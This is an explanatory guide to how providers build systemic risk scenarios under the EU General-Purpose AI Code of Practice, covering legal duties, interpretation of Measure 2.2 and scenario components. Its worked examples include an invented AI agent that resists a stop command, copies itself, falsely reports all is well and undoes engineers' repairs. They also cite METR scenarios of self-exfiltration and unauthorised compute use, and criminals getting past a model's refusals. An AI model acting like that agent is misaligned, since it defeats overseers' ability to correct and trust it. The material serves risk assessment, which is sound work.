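# Building systemic risk scenarios under the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

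## What is a systemic risk scenario, and where does it sit in the Code?

The EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a set of voluntary commitments for companies that develop general-purpose AI models. These models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can do many different tasks, and other firms build them into their own products. Independent experts drafted the Code of Practice for the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these companies, and the Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025. Its three chapters are Transparency, Copyright, and Safety and Security. Only the Safety and Security chapter (below, "the Code") deals with large-scale harm from the most advanced models, and it is the only chapter in which companies commit to writing scenarios.

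A systemic risk scenario describes how a general-purpose AI model might cause large-scale harm or help someone else cause it. Companies that have signed the Code must write scenarios for every systemic risk they identify, and they use these scenarios in their later analysis. Measure 2.2 sets out this duty in one sentence, which requires "appropriate" scenarios but does not specify how many or how detailed they should be.

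### The legal duty behind the Code

The Code is meant to help companies comply with the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. A "provider" under the Act is a company that develops a general-purpose model and places it on the EU market. Under *Article 55*, providers of models "with systemic risk" must do four things:

- evaluate their models, including by attacking them in tests;
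- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level;
- track and report serious incidents;
- protect the models against theft and intrusion.

Scenarios serve the duty in Article 55(1)(b) to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The duty covers risks from a model's development, sale and use, including the sources of those risks. The word "scenario" does not appear in the article. The legislators left open how a company should assess a harm that has not happened yet, and the Code's drafters used scenarios to address that question.

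Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines systemic risk in three parts. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable damage to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. And it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the developer through the firms that build on the model to their users. On a plain reading, this excludes many ordinary harms. For example, a fraudulent email that a much weaker model could write just as well may be a crime, but it is not obviously a systemic risk.

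The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives two routes by which a model comes under these rules. The first is training that took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Above that threshold, the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities, and a provider that disagrees has to show why. The second is designation by the Commission, which can include a model below the threshold if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent. The Code's drafters expected the rules to affect roughly 5 to 15 companies. The rules apply wherever a company has its headquarters, as the Commission explains in its questions and answers, and they also cover models that a provider offers for free.

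### What a signature is worth

Signing the Code is optional. In its notice on the *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission calls the Code a "voluntary, practical tool". A signatory can use the Code to show that it meets Article 55, but the AI Office can still find that the company has not complied. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues write in the first objective of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

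Until a European harmonised standard is published, providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance, but this does not give them a "presumption of conformity", as some papers on the Code claim. A presumption would be considerably stronger, because a company that has one counts as compliant until an authority shows otherwise. Article 55(2) reserves it for providers that comply with harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the EU's standards bodies write at the Commission's request, and only to the extent that those standards cover the duties in question. The EU's legislators confirmed in July 2026 that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity", in recital 41 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act.

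A provider that doesn't sign the Code must still assess and mitigate its systemic risks and satisfy the Commission that its method is adequate, but it does not have to produce anything called a scenario. In practice, the Code is still the usual model because most of the relevant providers have signed it, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

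### The four steps, and the place of scenarios in them

Signatories carry out a full risk assessment before they place a model on the market. They repeat it when they have reason to think their earlier conclusions no longer hold, and for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Samwald and colleagues divide the assessment into four steps:

1. Identify the systemic risks that stem from the model.
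2. Analyse each of them. The provider gathers background information, tests the model, works out the pathways to harm, estimates how probable and how severe the harm is, and keeps watching once the model is on the market.
3. Decide whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria that the provider has set down and justified in its own safety framework, with a safety margin on top.
4. If the risks are not acceptable, add safety or security measures and go back to step 1.

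A provider may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. It does not have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that still apply.

Scenarios belong to step 1, which has two halves. Under Measure 2.1 the provider draws up a list of systemic risks, and under Measure 2.2 it develops scenarios for every risk on that list. Four risks, the "specified systemic risks" of Appendix 1.4, go on the list whatever the model:

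- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks: the model makes such weapons much easier to obtain or use, or makes an attack or accident much worse.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably steer, change or switch off a model.
- Cyber offence: the model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale, for example against critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation: someone uses the model to distort what large populations, or people with high-stakes decisions to take, believe or do.

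The provider must identify the rest of the list itself, under the five types of risk in Appendix 1.1: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code gives examples that signatories must draw on, including major accidents, public mental health, privacy, the environment, economic security, democratic processes and concentration of power.

The provider then checks each candidate against three essential characteristics, which repeat the three parts of the legal definition. Six others add weight but are not essential, including how fast the risk could materialise, how hard it would be to reverse and whether it tends to set off other risks. The provider also considers the sources of the risk. Appendix 1.3 lists many possible sources, including a model's capabilities, its tendencies, and circumstances such as the tools it can access or the number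 of people who use it.

A signatory therefore always has to write scenarios for at least four risks, even if it believes its model adds almost nothing to one of them. It should also update its list of risks, and the scenarios based on it, because providers must take account of serious incidents and near misses involving their own model or similar ones, including competitors' models.

### How a scenario differs from its neighbours

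The Code's glossary defines a systemic risk scenario as "a scenario in which a systemic risk stemming from a model might materialise". The definition does not explain what a scenario is, so the table clarifies the term by comparing a scenario with the other things a provider has to produce. The example is an invented attack on water companies.

| Term | Where it belongs in the Code | In the water example |
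|---|---|---|
| Risk | Measure 2.1 and Appendix 1.4 | Cyber offence: a model could enable large-scale attacks on critical infrastructure. |
| Scenario | Measure 2.2 | A criminal group with no experience of industrial systems uses the model to find an unknown flaw in remote-access software that many water companies share. It stops the pumps in several cities at once and demands a ransom. |
| Risk model | Measure 3.3 | The steps the group must complete, from getting past the model's safeguards to reaching the pump controls, with the conditions for each step and the amount of help the model gives. |
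| Forecast | Measure 3.4, as an estimate of probability and severity | A 5% chance that an attack of this kind cuts off at least 100,000 people in the EU within two years. |
| Evaluation task | Measure 3.2 | On an isolated copy of the software, the model has 24 hours to find the flaw and write code that exploits it. |

A risk is a category of harm that can include many scenarios. In one, the attacker might be a foreign intelligence service that plants its code and waits. In another, it might be a single disgruntled engineer. Each could call for different safeguards, which is one reason to write more than one scenario.

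The word "might" in the glossary means that a scenario includes no claim about likelihood, so the absence of an attack doesn't refute it. Providers do have to make forecasts, which can turn out badly calibrated, but they do so under other headings. They estimate the probability and severity of each harm, and when they will have a model that passes the highest "risk tier" their models have reached so far. A risk tier is a measurable level, defined at least by what a model can do, that a provider uses to judge whether a risk is acceptable.

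An evaluation task usually tests only one step in a scenario. If the model cannot write the exploit, that route to the water companies looks less plausible, at least for this model and this amount of effort. If the model can write it, the scenario is still some way from proven, because the group would also have to enter a real network, avoid detection, understand the pumps and collect its money.

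The boundary between a scenario and a risk model is blurred. Samwald and colleagues define risk modelling as "a structured process aimed at specifying pathways" by which a systemic risk might materialise, which also describes writing a careful scenario. (Many in the industry call this "threat modelling"; the drafters avoided the phrase because it has a narrower meaning in cybersecurity.) The two differ mostly in their order and the standard they must meet. Scenarios come first, and the risk model must build on them. The risk model must also use methods that are at least state of the art, while scenarios need only be "appropriate". Under these definitions, one provider could write the water scenario in two sentences and leave the causal steps to the risk model, while another could put all the steps into the scenario.

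### Where enforcement stands in December 2026

The duties in Article 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. The AI Office spent that year in what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers, and it still prefers to try these first. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, ask for access to a model to evaluate it, require a provider to reduce a risk, and ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million. For models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, the rules apply only from 2 August 2027, according to the European Commission (2025).

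The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, rewrote many parts of the AI Act. But it changed only one paragraph of Articles 51 to 56, which contain the rules on general-purpose models, and left Article 55 as it was in 2024. The changed paragraph, Article 56(6), used to let the Commission approve a code of practice by implementing act and so give it general validity across the Union. The amendment removed that power. The Commission still assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result, and it may still set common rules of its own if the AI Office finds a code inadequate.

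The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within weeks of the August deadline, on 24 August 2026 according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. That date fits a statement the same week by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, that the Commission had just used its new powers for the first time (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received a request. The requests came after several hacking incidents that involved models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, adds that companies whose models carry systemic risk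 had to answer extra questions on Article 55.

According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission contacted OpenAI and Anthropic again in November. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response. Uuk also describes an open letter in which The Future Society and two other civil society groups urged EU leaders to go beyond requests and, if necessary, to use measures up to fines and removal from the market. The signatories complained that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

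The Commission can request a provider's scenarios. Under Article 91 of the Act, it may ask for the documents a provider has drawn up to comply with Article 55, and for anything else it needs to judge compliance. The provider must supply them, and risks a fine if the answer is incorrect, incomplete or misleading. Signatories have also promised, in Measure 10.1, to keep track of the processes and key decisions in their risk assessments so that they can show them to the AI Office on request.

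## How many scenarios does the Code require, and in how much detail?

Measure 2.2 requires scenarios to be appropriate, "including regarding the number and level of detail", but it sets no minimum and gives no template or example. On the best reading, a provider needs at least one scenario for every risk on its list, and usually several for each of the four specified risks. In total, it needs as many scenarios as its tests and release decision depend on. No court or regulator appears to have confirmed this reading.

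EU lawyers usually interpret a text by its wording, context and purpose. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) applies this method to Commitment 8, which covers who in a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. The paper also draws on two general principles of EU law: proportionality and *effet utile*, the idea that lawyers should read a provision so that it has a practical effect. The same method works for Measure 2.2.

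### The wording

Because the Code uses the words "for each", a provider must cover every systemic risk it identifies. The four specified risks are always on the list, so every provider needs at least four scenarios. A provider that also identifies a risk to public mental health needs at least five.

The plural "scenarios" is only weak evidence that the Code requires more than one per risk, which would raise the minimum from four to eight. A landlord who must "provide keys for each flat" may provide just one key for a flat with one lock. The glossary also applies its definitions to all grammatical variations of a term, so it treats "scenario" and "scenarios" alike. Appendix 3.2 of the Code even uses the singular, where it requires providers to match the abilities of misuse actors "relevant to the systemic risk scenario" when they test a model.

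According to the Code's glossary, the items that follow the word "including" are a minimum, and the set may contain others. Scenarios must therefore be appropriate in more than just number and level of detail. A provider could write twelve detailed scenarios about lone amateurs and still fall short if the greater danger comes from a well-funded group.

Measure 2.2 sets no figure, and this looks deliberate because the Code uses exact figures elsewhere. For example, Signatories must give the AI Office at least five random samples from each relevant model evaluation, and they have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

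The drafting history is also consistent with the final text having no quota for scenarios. Article 56 of the AI Act allows a code of practice to include key performance indicators (measurable targets) where appropriate. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped these indicators and sharpened the reporting duties instead. This is only weak evidence, because the decision concerned the whole Code.

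### What "appropriate" means

The Code's glossary gives "appropriate" a narrower meaning than it has in everyday English, where the word would leave the matter largely to the provider. The glossary also relates the term to two other standards.

| Term | Meaning in the glossary, shortened | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate | Suitable and necessary for the purpose of assessing or mitigating systemic risk | Scenarios (Measure 2.2), monitoring after release (3.5), safety mitigations (5.1) |
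| Best practice | What providers of these models accept as the best way to assess and mitigate systemic risks at a given time | One way to be "appropriate" |
| State of the art | The forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice | Model evaluations (3.2), risk modelling (3.3), risk estimates (3.4) |

EU courts also use "suitable" and "necessary" as two of the tests for whether a measure is proportionate. Here, "suitable" sets a lower limit, because the scenarios must be good enough for their purpose. "Necessary" can work as an upper limit, because a provider does not need a scenario that would not change its assessment.

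Best practice depends on what the providers themselves accept, so if they all wrote thin scenarios, they might come to regard these as best practice. The words "suitable and necessary" guard against this, because a common practice can still be unsuitable for its purpose.

The difference between "appropriate" and "state of the art" is also smaller than it appears in the table. Under recital (a), appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless the provider can conclusively rule out the risk with a simpler measure. A provider whose model gives expert-level help with virology would therefore struggle to defend a two-line biological scenario.

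Under Recital (c), however, the degree of scrutiny, particularly the level of detail in documentation, should be proportionate to the risk. Providers can also reuse scenarios from an earlier model if nothing relevant has changed. Under Recital (h), smaller companies should be able to comply in simplified ways.

### A test for whether the set is sufficient

Recital (i) calls for "purposive interpretation", which means reading each measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. Under Commitment 2, the more specific purpose of risk identification, including the scenarios, is to help the provider analyse each risk and decide whether it is acceptable. A set of scenarios is therefore sufficient if it can support the evaluations and decisions that depend on it.

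A provider can apply this test by looking for a plausible route to harm that is missing from the set and would change a test, a risk estimate, a safeguard or the release decision. It can also look for scenarios that it could delete without changing any of these.

Suppose the provider's only scenario for cyber offence is the invented attack on water companies, carried out by a criminal group with no experience of industrial systems. Its tests then have to match what such a group could get out of the model. A foreign intelligence service could spend far more on computing power and might retrain the model to remove its safeguards, so those tests could understate the danger. The provider needs a scenario for that attacker too, unless it can explain why the case is irrelevant. Another scenario in which the same criminals use the same flaw against a gas supplier may add very little.

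The same test determines how much detail a scenario needs. The attacker's skills and budget usually matter because they affect how the provider tests the model. The name of the city rarely matters, and vivid details can make a scenario seem more likely than it is.

### Is one scenario per risk enough?

A provider could argue that one general scenario per risk satisfies Measure 2.2. The best argument for this reading is that the scenario could be short and leave the detail to the risk model.

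For the specified risks, this is hard to reconcile with the rest of the Code. Harmful manipulation, for example, includes both sending personalised messages to large numbers of voters and misleading one minister over a long conversation. A test designed for one would show little about the other. CBRN risks are just as varied, covering four kinds of weapon and both accidents and attacks.

Appendix 2.2 raises a further problem. It lets a provider treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one, which spares the provider some duties, including external evaluation. One condition is that the provider does not foresee any "materially different systemic risk scenario" for the new model. If its only scenario were that somebody uses the model for a cyberattack, the provider could meet this condition for almost any later model. The other conditions, such as benchmark scores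 no higher than the earlier model's, would still apply, but this one would have almost no effect. Under *effet utile*, lawyers should avoid a reading with that result.

One short scenario is not enough as a general rule, but it may still be enough where a risk is remote and the provider can easily show this.

### Does every pathway need its own scenario?

A much stricter reading also starts from Appendix 2.2. If a "materially different" scenario is enough to distinguish two models, perhaps a provider must write a scenario for every materially different pathway. The precautionary principle in recital (g) gives this reading some support, especially for risks where scientific data are scarce.

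Appendix 2.2 explains how a provider should compare two models, but it doesn't require the provider to list every scenario for either of them. Samwald and colleagues use the word "pathways" in their definition of risk modelling, not in their definition of a scenario. If every pathway needed its own scenario, the number of pathways would determine the number of scenarios, and there would be little reason to require an "appropriate" number.

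The strict reading would also be unworkable, because five kinds of attacker, six kinds of target and four ways to access the model give 120 combinations for cyber offence alone. A provider should be able to group pathways that need the same tests and safeguards, if it can explain the grouping. "Materially different" is still a useful guide to when a group is too broad.

### What a provider must write down

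No provision expressly requires a list of scenarios. The Model Report, which a provider sends to the AI Office when it places a model on the market, comes closest. Under Measure 7.3 the report must contain, among other things:

- the process the provider used to identify systemic risks;
- its assumptions and uncertainties about how people will use the model and build it into other systems;
- the results of its risk modelling;
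- an explanation of how it brought out the model's full abilities in each relevant evaluation.

Much of the scenarios' content will probably appear under these headings. For example, a provider cannot easily show that it matched the abilities of likely attackers without describing those attackers.

There is also a good argument that the report must cover the scenarios themselves. Measure 7.3 opens by requiring a description of the "results" of risk identification, and Commitment 2 makes developing scenarios part of identification. The list that follows begins with "including", so it is a minimum. A provider could reply that the drafters named many documents and would have named the scenarios if they wanted them in the report. The text supports both positions, though the opening words favour disclosure.

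Providers also have to describe their methods in their safety framework, the document that sets out how they manage systemic risk overall. Measure 1.1 requires a "high-level description" of their processes, which should cover how they develop scenarios. How much else the description should include is open to interpretation. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has published a template for such frameworks that marks the parts based on its own reading of this requirement (METR, 2025).

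Measure 10.1 partly fills this gap by requiring signatories to keep track of "key decisions". These very likely include the choice of scenarios, since leaving one out can change the result. Signatories must also keep track of their reasons for relying on a particular best practice or state-of-the-art method. But they need not keep these records in one place, and can wait to compile them until the AI Office asks. The Code's ten-year retention rule appears before this part of the measure, so it may not apply to these records.

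### What the AI Office could ask for

Under these commitments and Article 91 of the Act, the AI Office could reasonably ask a signatory for:

- the scenarios for each identified risk, in whatever form the provider recorded them;
- the reasons for their number and level of detail, including any serious candidates that the provider rejected;
- the evaluations, risk estimates and safeguards that depend on each scenario;
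- the date of the last review, and any changes after an incident.

A provider that kept no record could still explain its choices if asked, but it would have trouble showing that it had complied with Measure 10.1, even if its scenarios were sensible.

Incidents give the AI Office a reason to ask about a provider's scenarios. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other firms. A signatory that reports a serious incident under Measure 9.2 must describe the chain of events that led to it. Officials could compare that chain with the scenarios the provider wrote beforehand. If the scenarios left it out, the provider would need a reason. The omission wouldn't prove a breach, because no set of scenarios can cover everything.

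### What lawyers and officials have said so far

Little of the published commentary deals directly with Measure 2.2. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) paraphrases the duty as anticipating how each risk could appear in real settings. This suggests scenarios should be concrete, but it does not indicate how many are needed. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner (BCLP) tells clients in *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the Code contains "granular detail" on developing scenarios. That is wrong for Measure 2.2, and a company that relied on it could waste time looking for instructions that do not exist. An earlier METR template offers example wording for scenarios, with a warning that the Code does not prescribe it.

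Scholars have begun with the Act rather than the Code. In the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026), general editor Christoph Winter notes that many of the most important provisions on general-purpose AI models "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation".

Guidance from the AI Office would carry more weight, because recital (i) requires signatories to read the Code together with that guidance. The office appears to have published none on the number or detail of scenarios. It also discusses the Code with signatories in a joint taskforce, but CADE Project's summary of the July 2026 meeting, *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, does not mention scenarios.

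### Open standard or fixed rule?

Measure 2.2 is what lawyers call a standard, like a duty to drive carefully, rather than a rule, like a speed limit. A rule might have required five scenarios per risk, or the same set from every provider.

The main argument for a standard over a fixed rule is that the technology changes quickly. A list written in July 2025 might not have included a developer's own agents breaking into other companies. Providers also differ, since a model that anyone can download raises different problems from one that a company keeps on its own servers. A quota is also easy to satisfy on paper, because a provider can turn one scenario into five by changing the target. A rule would be possible, since some governments plan for emergencies with a fixed national list of scenarios, but somebody would have to keep the list up to date.

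The drawback is uncertainty. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the AI Act institutionalises uncertainty about systemic risk instead of resolving it. Measure 2.2 is a small example, because a careful provider cannot know in advance whether six scenarios for cyber offence are enough, and a less careful one can write two and call them appropriate.

Open-ended requirements also make providers hard to compare. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that existing requirements leave providers "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate, document and communicate biological risks, and that their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. Scenarios could add to the problem, because similar test results can mean quite different things if one company assumes an attacker with no training and another assumes a graduate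 biologist.

IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports that several members of the European Parliament accused the Commission of allowing late changes that weakened risk assessment and mitigation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, instead considers the chapter a minimum standard that goes far beyond current industry practice. Both views could be right if industry practice was weak to begin with.

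Martino Lena's main objection in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) is that outsiders can see little of how providers use their freedom. For example, when OpenAI tested the capabilities of GPT-6 Astra, it counted refusals as successes because it assumed the model was able to help but unwilling. She considers this defensible, but OpenAI did not identify it in its report as a value judgement rather than a technical step. A decision to leave out a scenario is even harder to see, because it may not appear in the report at all. Martino Lena opposes fixed safety standards and proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points where providers make such judgements, and that providers justify their decision at each one.

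The Code already contains two compromises between a standard and a rule. Appendix 3.4 requires enough time for evaluations and adds that at least 20 business days is appropriate in most cases. Measure 8.1 sets out one way of allocating responsibility, and a provider that follows it is presumed to have complied. The AI Office could do something similar for scenarios, for example by suggesting that three are appropriate for most specified risks and that at least one should involve a well-resourced attacker. A more modest change would be to require the Model Report to include the scenarios and the reasons for choosing them. This would not set a number, but the AI Office would no longer have to ask for the list.

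## Which actors, conditions and causal steps belong in a scenario?

The Code does not list the parts of a scenario. Its definition mentions only a model and a systemic risk that might materialise, so a scenario must at least connect a model to harm on a systemic scale. A provider needs a scenario with more parts than these to test the model and estimate the harm.

The table lists seven parts of a usable scenario. "Stated" means the part follows from the Code's definitions, "implied" means another provision would be hard to apply without it, and "open" means the provider can choose.

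| Part | What the scenario should specify | Status in the Code | Where to find material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and access | The version of the model, and how people get to use it | Model stated; version and access implied | Glossary, Appendix 1.3.3 |
| Actor or propensity | Who misuses the model, or which tendency of the model leads to harm | Actor implied for misuse; propensity open | Appendices 1.3.2, 1.3.3 and 3.2 |
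| Tools and surrounding system | What the model can reach and do | Implied | Recital (b), Appendix 3.2 |
| Causal steps | How the model's output or actions lead to harm | Open, because they can go in the risk model | Measure 3.3 |
| Vulnerable environment | Why these victims or systems are exposed | Open | Appendix 1.3.3 |
| Safeguards | What could stop the harm, and whether it works | Open | Measure 7.3, Appendix 3.3 |
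| Harm | How large, fast and reversible it is | Large scale stated; the rest open | Appendix 1.2 |

Most of the material for a scenario comes from Appendices 1.2 and 1.3, which apply to all of Commitment 2, including its scenarios. Appendix 1.3 lists 37 possible sources of risk: 14 capabilities, 10 propensities (tendencies in how a model behaves), and 13 affordances and other factors, such as the tools a model can use and the amount of human oversight.

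The appendix does not show how these sources combine. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), a paper on whether benchmarks can serve as evidence of compliance, notes that the Code does not explicitly map the four specified risks to capabilities and propensities, so the paper's expert team created a mapping. For loss of control, the team combined autonomy, self-reasoning and the ability to evade human oversight, and judged that the risk grows if a model can also copy or improve itself. Appendix 1.4 helps a little by naming several things from which loss of control may emerge, including deception and power-seeking, but the provider still has to turn them into a sequence of events.

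### The model and the system around it

The word "model" in the Code usually covers several versions of a model. Samwald and colleagues include the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and any version that many people use. A scenario about a public chatbot may therefore miss the danger from an unrestricted version that only employees can use.

How an actor gets access to the model determines which safeguards are available. A provider can close a customer's account, but it can't take back a copy that someone has downloaded or stolen.

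Under recital (b), a provider's assessment should also cover the system around the model, including its architecture, other software and the computing power available when the model runs, as far as the provider can reasonably foresee them. A model that can only answer questions might advise an attacker, but one that can also browse the web and run code might carry out some of the attack itself.

A provider cannot foresee every risk. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that some risks arise only after somebody builds the model into a particular agent, with particular tools, in a particular setting. An agent is an AI system that can take many actions towards a goal with little supervision. The provider can at least record which tools each scenario assumes, so that it is easier to see which scenarios to review if customers later connect the model to something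 else. Under Measure 7.6, a material change in how people integrate a model can also be a reason to update the Model Report.

Safeguards are best listed as a separate entry. If a scenario ends when the model refuses to help, the provider learns little about the harm that could follow if the refusal failed. Measure 7.3 requires the Model Report to compare the risk with safeguards in place against the risk from the fully elicited model, so a scenario should work in both conditions. The entry should also include safeguards that other people control, such as a hospital's backups.

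### How precisely should a scenario describe the actor?

Two appendices of the Code suggest that a scenario should specify malicious actors' skill, resources, motive and number. Appendix 3.2 requires evaluators to match these actors' ability to draw out what the model can do, which is impossible if the scenario mentions only "a malicious actor". Appendix 1.3.3 lists the "potential number, capacity, and motivation of malicious actors" as a source of risk.

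Motive can change the harm an attack causes as well as its likelihood. Criminals who want a ransom have a reason to let the victim recover after paying, while a group that wants to cause chaos does not.

The number of actors is easy to overlook when a scenario describes only one attacker. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) builds its risk models from four factors: the number of actors, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. If 20 groups each make five attempts a year and 2% of attempts succeed, there will be two successful attacks a year. If an AI model doubles the success rate, there will be four. If it also makes the attack easy enough that another 20 groups make as many attempts with the same success rate, there will be eight, but a scenario about one group would miss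 this second increase.

The Code contains one actor described in this kind of detail. Its glossary defines "non-state external threats" as hostile operations by non-state actors that:

- are roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals;
- spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation;
- already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks, but no access to the target organisation.

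The drafters wrote this definition for model security, to help a provider decide whom it must stop from stealing its model under Measure 6.1. It does not describe the people most likely to misuse a model after release, and a provider that copied it into every scenario would miss both amateurs and foreign governments. Amateurs matter especially because two of the specified risks, CBRN and cyber offence, expressly include lowering barriers to entry.

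The format is still worth borrowing. The definition leaves out the group's motive and the number of similar groups, so a misuse scenario should add both. It should also describe the group's skill with AI, since ten excellent hackers may know little about retraining a model or building an agent around it.

### From the first step to the harm

Murray and colleagues recommend two standard engineering methods for working out a chain of events. Fault tree analysis starts with the harm and works backwards to its possible causes. Event tree analysis starts with an initial event and follows the ways it could develop.

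A provider tends to learn different things by working backwards from a harm than by working forwards from an initial event. If it starts with 40 hospitals cancelling operations on the same day, it may realise that the hospitals would probably need a weakness in common, such as a shared supplier. Starting with one stolen password, it may find that most of the sequences of events that could follow end in a minor incident.

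A sensible minimum for a scenario is each step where the AI model makes a real difference and each step where a safeguard could stop the harm. The risk model can fill in the other steps. The scenario should describe the environment in enough detail to explain why the harm spreads. The same attack could close one hospital for an afternoon or a whole region's hospitals for weeks, depending on how far the hospitals share computer systems and whether staff can work on paper.

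For the harm itself, four of the six contributing characteristics in Appendix 1.2.2 translate easily into questions about a scenario:

- **Speed:** How long is there between the first warning and serious harm, and could anyone respond in that time?
- **Cascades:** What else would fail, and could the harm set off another systemic risk?
- **Reversibility:** What could people repair, how long would it take, and what would be permanent?
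- **Asymmetry:** How few people or events could cause harm on this scale?

The other two characteristics are whether the risk grows with the model's capabilities and with its reach. They are more useful for deciding when to revisit a scenario, for example after a stronger version comes out or the number of users doubles. None of the six characteristics is essential, so a provider should not drop a scenario just because the harm is slow or reversible.

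### The examples in METR's template

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) includes short scenarios that providers can adapt. METR marks them as optional and "not comprehensive". The November 2025 version has four for cyber offence, two for CBRN and eleven for loss of control.

There are no scenarios for harmful manipulation, even though every signatory must write some. But signatories discussed identifying such scenarios at the third meeting of their taskforce with the Commission, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

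METR's examples are one to three sentences long and leave many details for the provider to add. In one, somebody with basic knowledge of biology develops a dangerous pathogen with step-by-step help from the model. The example specifies the actor's skill and the kind of help, but not the motive, the budget, the safeguards or the number of people harmed.

Three of the four cyber examples mention no human attacker. In one, "an AI system" studies the networks of power grids and attacks several substations at once, but it is unclear whether anyone instructed it to. An evaluator would not know which attacker's abilities to replicate, or whether to test the model's obedience to a criminal or its behaviour without instructions.

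METR's November revision barely changed the scenarios. In August 2025, METR had divided the eleven loss-of-control examples between "Automated AI R&D" and "Deceptive alignment" (a model that appears to share its developers' aims but does not). In November it put them all under "Loss of control", the Code's term, and brought some of the wording closer to the Code's. A change elsewhere in the template may matter more. METR added a note that one risk tier may not cover all the relevant scenarios for a risk, because helping novices and helping experts are different dangers.

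METR had already made the larger changes by August. Its first version, based on the third draft of the Code, placed the scenarios directly under the risk tiers and gave four of the six cyber examples a figure for economic damage, such as $10–100 billion for a self-spreading worm. METR later replaced the figures with "$X billion" and moved the scenarios to the section on risk estimation. Placeholders are reasonable in a template, but a provider that leaves them in has not specified the scale of the harm.

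METR also moved two examples from cyber offence to what is now the loss-of-control list. In one, an AI system copies its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of the company. In the other, it takes over computing power without permission. Both involve breaking through computer security but can happen without a human criminal.

### Two worked scenarios

The two scenarios below are invented, and their figures are assumptions rather than estimates. In one, a small criminal group attacks hospital networks. In the other, a cloud company loses control of an AI agent that maintains its data centres, although nobody involved wants to cause harm.

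| Field | Criminals attack hospitals | Agent in the data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Model and access | The public version, through ordinary paid accounts | The standard business version, which the cloud company uses as its contract allows |
| Actor or propensity | Six criminals with some hacking experience but no knowledge of hospital systems. They have three months and €100,000, and want a ransom. About 30 similar groups exist. | No attacker. The model tends to pursue a goal beyond the limits of its instructions, and to hide actions that people might stop. |
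| Tools and surrounding system | Agent software that can run code and keep working for days | Permission to change maintenance software and start new copies of the agent |
| Causal steps | The group gets past the model's refusals. The model helps it break into a shared supplier and adapt the attack to each hospital. The group locks patient records in 40 hospitals overnight. | Engineers tell the agent to prevent interruptions. It treats their later command to stop as an interruption, starts copies elsewhere and reports that all is well. The copies undo the engineers' repairs. |
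| Vulnerable environment | The hospitals depend on one supplier and have few staff who can work without computers | Many data centres use the same software, and engineers rely on the agent's own reports |
| Safeguards | Refusals, monitoring of accounts, the supplier's security, offline backups | Human approval for major changes, activity logs, the stop command, a separate way to cut the power |
| Harm | Hospitals in two countries cancel operations for two weeks. They recover most records, but some patients die. | The company shuts down whole sites, which interrupts banks and public services in several countries for days. It takes months to be sure that no copies remain. |

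The entries for the environment and the harm look much the same in both scenarios, and the largest difference is in the second row. The provider can compare the skills, money and motive of the group in the hospital scenario with what it knows about real criminals, but the data centre scenario has nobody to assess in this way. The engineers who gave the agent its instructions and permissions still matter, but they were trying to do their jobs.

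### Why attacker templates fit loss of control badly

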